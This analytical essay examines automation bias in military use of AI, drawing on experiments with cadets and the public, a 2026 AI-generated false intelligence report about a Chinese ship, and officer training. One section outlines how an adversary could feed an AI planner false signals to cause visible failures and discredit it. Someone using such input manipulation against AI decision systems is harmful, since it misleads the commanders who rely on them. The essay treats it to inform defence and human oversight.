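*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then identified ten more, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds to decide. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. Participants were told that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that the source was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

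Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rate includes changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures how much people listened to the AI rather than how often it misled them.

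The follow-up with Samotin measured errors directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds, and when it was, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

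Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about as often as the public did, which would make excessive distrust the more common mistake. But the number of rounds they counted suggests that this figure includes people who had no reason to change their first answer because it already matched the advice. If so, the figure overstates how often people distrusted correct advice.

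Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but cadets may also differ from other young people in ways that nobody measured.

### When there is nothing to check against

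Two other experiments suggest opposite answers. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

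People gave way far more easily in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 participants in the first experiment saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. These figures imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were right, but not enough to stop random advice from making them less accurate.

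The difference probably comes from what the participants could check. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger had a gun, while the people with the robot had only a fading memory. A commander judging where an enemy army will attack next month is closer to the second situation. He may learn very little about the attack from what he can see for himself, such as his own front line.

People's stated trust in machines is a poor guide to how they behave. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant reported following the machine blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. These officers are much closer to real commanders than cadets are, but a survey of attitudes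 can't show whether they would notice bad advice.

Errors of omission matter more to a strategic deceiver than these experiments suggest. Fortitude and the Kursk operation both succeeded because the enemy left troops where they were. An AI planner would fail in the same way if it gave no warning about Normandy and nobody thought to look there. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure such errors. They also cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers could therefore be least likely to question a planner with a long record of good advice when it gives no warning.

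### Advice in fluent prose

A language model's explanations should make its mistakes easier to find, but *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations also make advice seem more credible. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, but can increase it in other cases. An officer can quickly check a claim that there are 12 tanks in a photograph, but to check a claim that the enemy's reserves point to an attack in the south, he would have to redo most of the estimate.

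The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

One way to reduce over-reliance, listed in *Trusting the Tool*, is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A commander could write down his own estimate first and keep it from the planner, so that its output couldn't simply repeat his. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it isn't enough. Participants in the robot study had already committed to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

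Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which officers review a language model's estimate of an enemy's plans while someone tries to deceive the model.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly caused an armed confrontation between the United States and China. An intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September).

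Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells how an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, armed troops were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had produced it and that its central claim was wrong.

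The evidence is thin in places. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the cargo really was, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says analysts believed the components were going to Iran, but the news accounts of CNN's report don't give a destination.

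This was an error. Nobody has reported that China or anyone else planted false information for the chatbot to find, so the case is not evidence of enemy deception. Homeland Security Newswire uses it to warn that enemies could corrupt the data such systems rely on. It is a reasonable illustration of how far a false claim can spread.

The case is mixed evidence about human review. The analyst was the first person who could have caught the mistake, but passed it on in a format that officers were used to trusting. Others caught it only shortly before the boarding, and they may have looked again because seizing a Chinese ship was so serious. A deceiver who wants the enemy to keep its reserves in place can avoid such a last-minute check, because leaving them there doesn't require anyone to approve an operation.

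One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools too readily. The West Point results give some reason to doubt that this impression applies to all young officers.

### Making a sound planner look unreliable

The ship error could also lead officials to dismiss a correct warning because AI helped to write it. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans on average, according to research cited in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*. A deceiver could cause such a mistake on purpose, as Askew and Salinas suggest when they advise commanders to flood enemy algorithms with false signals.

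Suppose a planner is right about 80 per cent of the time and a commander working alone about 60 per cent. If a deceiver causes one embarrassing failure that makes the commander ignore the planner for the next 20 decisions, the commander will get about 12 right instead of 16. The deceiver has caused about four extra mistakes with one trick, without needing to understand how the planner would have handled any of those decisions.

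Unlike most deceptions, this one works only if the target discovers it. A decoy that makes the planner recommend an airstrike on an empty field is most useful if the commander later sees photographs of the field. It would also help the deceiver if officers just heard that the planner was unreliable. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told, in a single sentence, that an adviser was well tested as when they were told that testing was still under way.

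It is sensible for a commander to trust the planner somewhat less after a failure, because the enemy may be able to repeat the trick when more is at stake. But a failure on one kind of problem should not discredit the planner on all the others. To help prevent this, a headquarters can record how often the planner and its own officers are right on each kind of question, though it will have few results to record for strategic estimates.

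No public account describes a deception of this kind against an AI planner. But it is easier to imagine than a phantom army group, because it needs only a few visible failures and no story that must stay consistent for weeks.

### Training officers to overrule the machine

Chinese military writers who plan attacks on enemy AI also worry about their own commanders' use of it. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that officers could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data, according to Singer and Graham. It called for simulations that include deception and for war games in which people work with machines and practise recognising and overruling bad advice. Later commentary said instructors should watch when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

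Asking for the reasons is the most useful part of the proposal, because an officer could do well in the exercise just by being suspicious of everything. Suppose that after training he overrules 80 per cent of bad recommendations but also 20 per cent of sound ones. If half the recommendations in the exercise are bad, four out of five of his overrides will be correct. If only one in 20 is bad in a real war, about one override in six will be correct.

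| Out of 100 recommendations | Exercise, half of them bad | War, one in 20 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad ones he overrules | 40 | 4 |
| Sound ones he overrules | 10 | 19 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 80% | 17% |

This could still be worthwhile if following a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a sound one. But an army that trains only on deceptions would teach its officers to expect deception too often and to distrust their AI planners, which would help an enemy trying to discredit those planners. Exercises therefore need many ordinary cases in which the right decision is to follow the planner's recommendation.

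The Chinese articles are proposals, and Singer and Graham give no results from the training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend something similar for American operators and commanders. They also want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps choose targets or recommends lethal force. They warn that officers who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. A commander who has never made an estimate without the planner would have no separate judgement to check its output against.

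### Is there time to disagree?

The usual objection is that modern war moves too fast for careful review. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks. One officer reviewing them all in a 12-hour shift would have had about two minutes for each, while ten officers dividing the targets would have had about 20. The number of people who actually reviewed them is not public.

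Kahn and colleagues think that early reports were probably wrong about Israeli operators having only seconds to approve each target suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. They think the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If the researchers are right, giving each operator more time would not have changed the main decision, which the commanders had already made.

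The objection is weaker for a deception like Fortitude, which gives a headquarters weeks to reconsider. The exception is the first day or two of an invasion, when a counter-attack has the best chance and reliable reports are scarce. A commander who doubts his planner during those days may not have time to find other evidence, and waiting for it would keep the reserves where the deceiver wants them.
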